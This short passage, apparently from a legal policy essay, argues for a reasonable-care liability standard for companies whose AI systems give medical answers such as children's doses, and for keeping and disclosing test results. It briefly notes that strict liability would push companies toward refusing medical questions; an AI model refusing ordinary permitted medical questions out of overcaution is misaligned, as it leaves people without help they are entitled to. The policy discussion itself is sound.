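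The law could divide the work of checking between companies and users by requiring companies to take reasonable care rather than to get every answer right. A company would then be liable if its tests had found a dangerous error about children's doses and it had left the error uncorrected. It would not be liable for every unforeseeable mistake, so it would have less reason to refuse medical questions. Parents suing over harm would still have to prove what the company knew, which would be difficult unless the company had to keep and disclose its test results.
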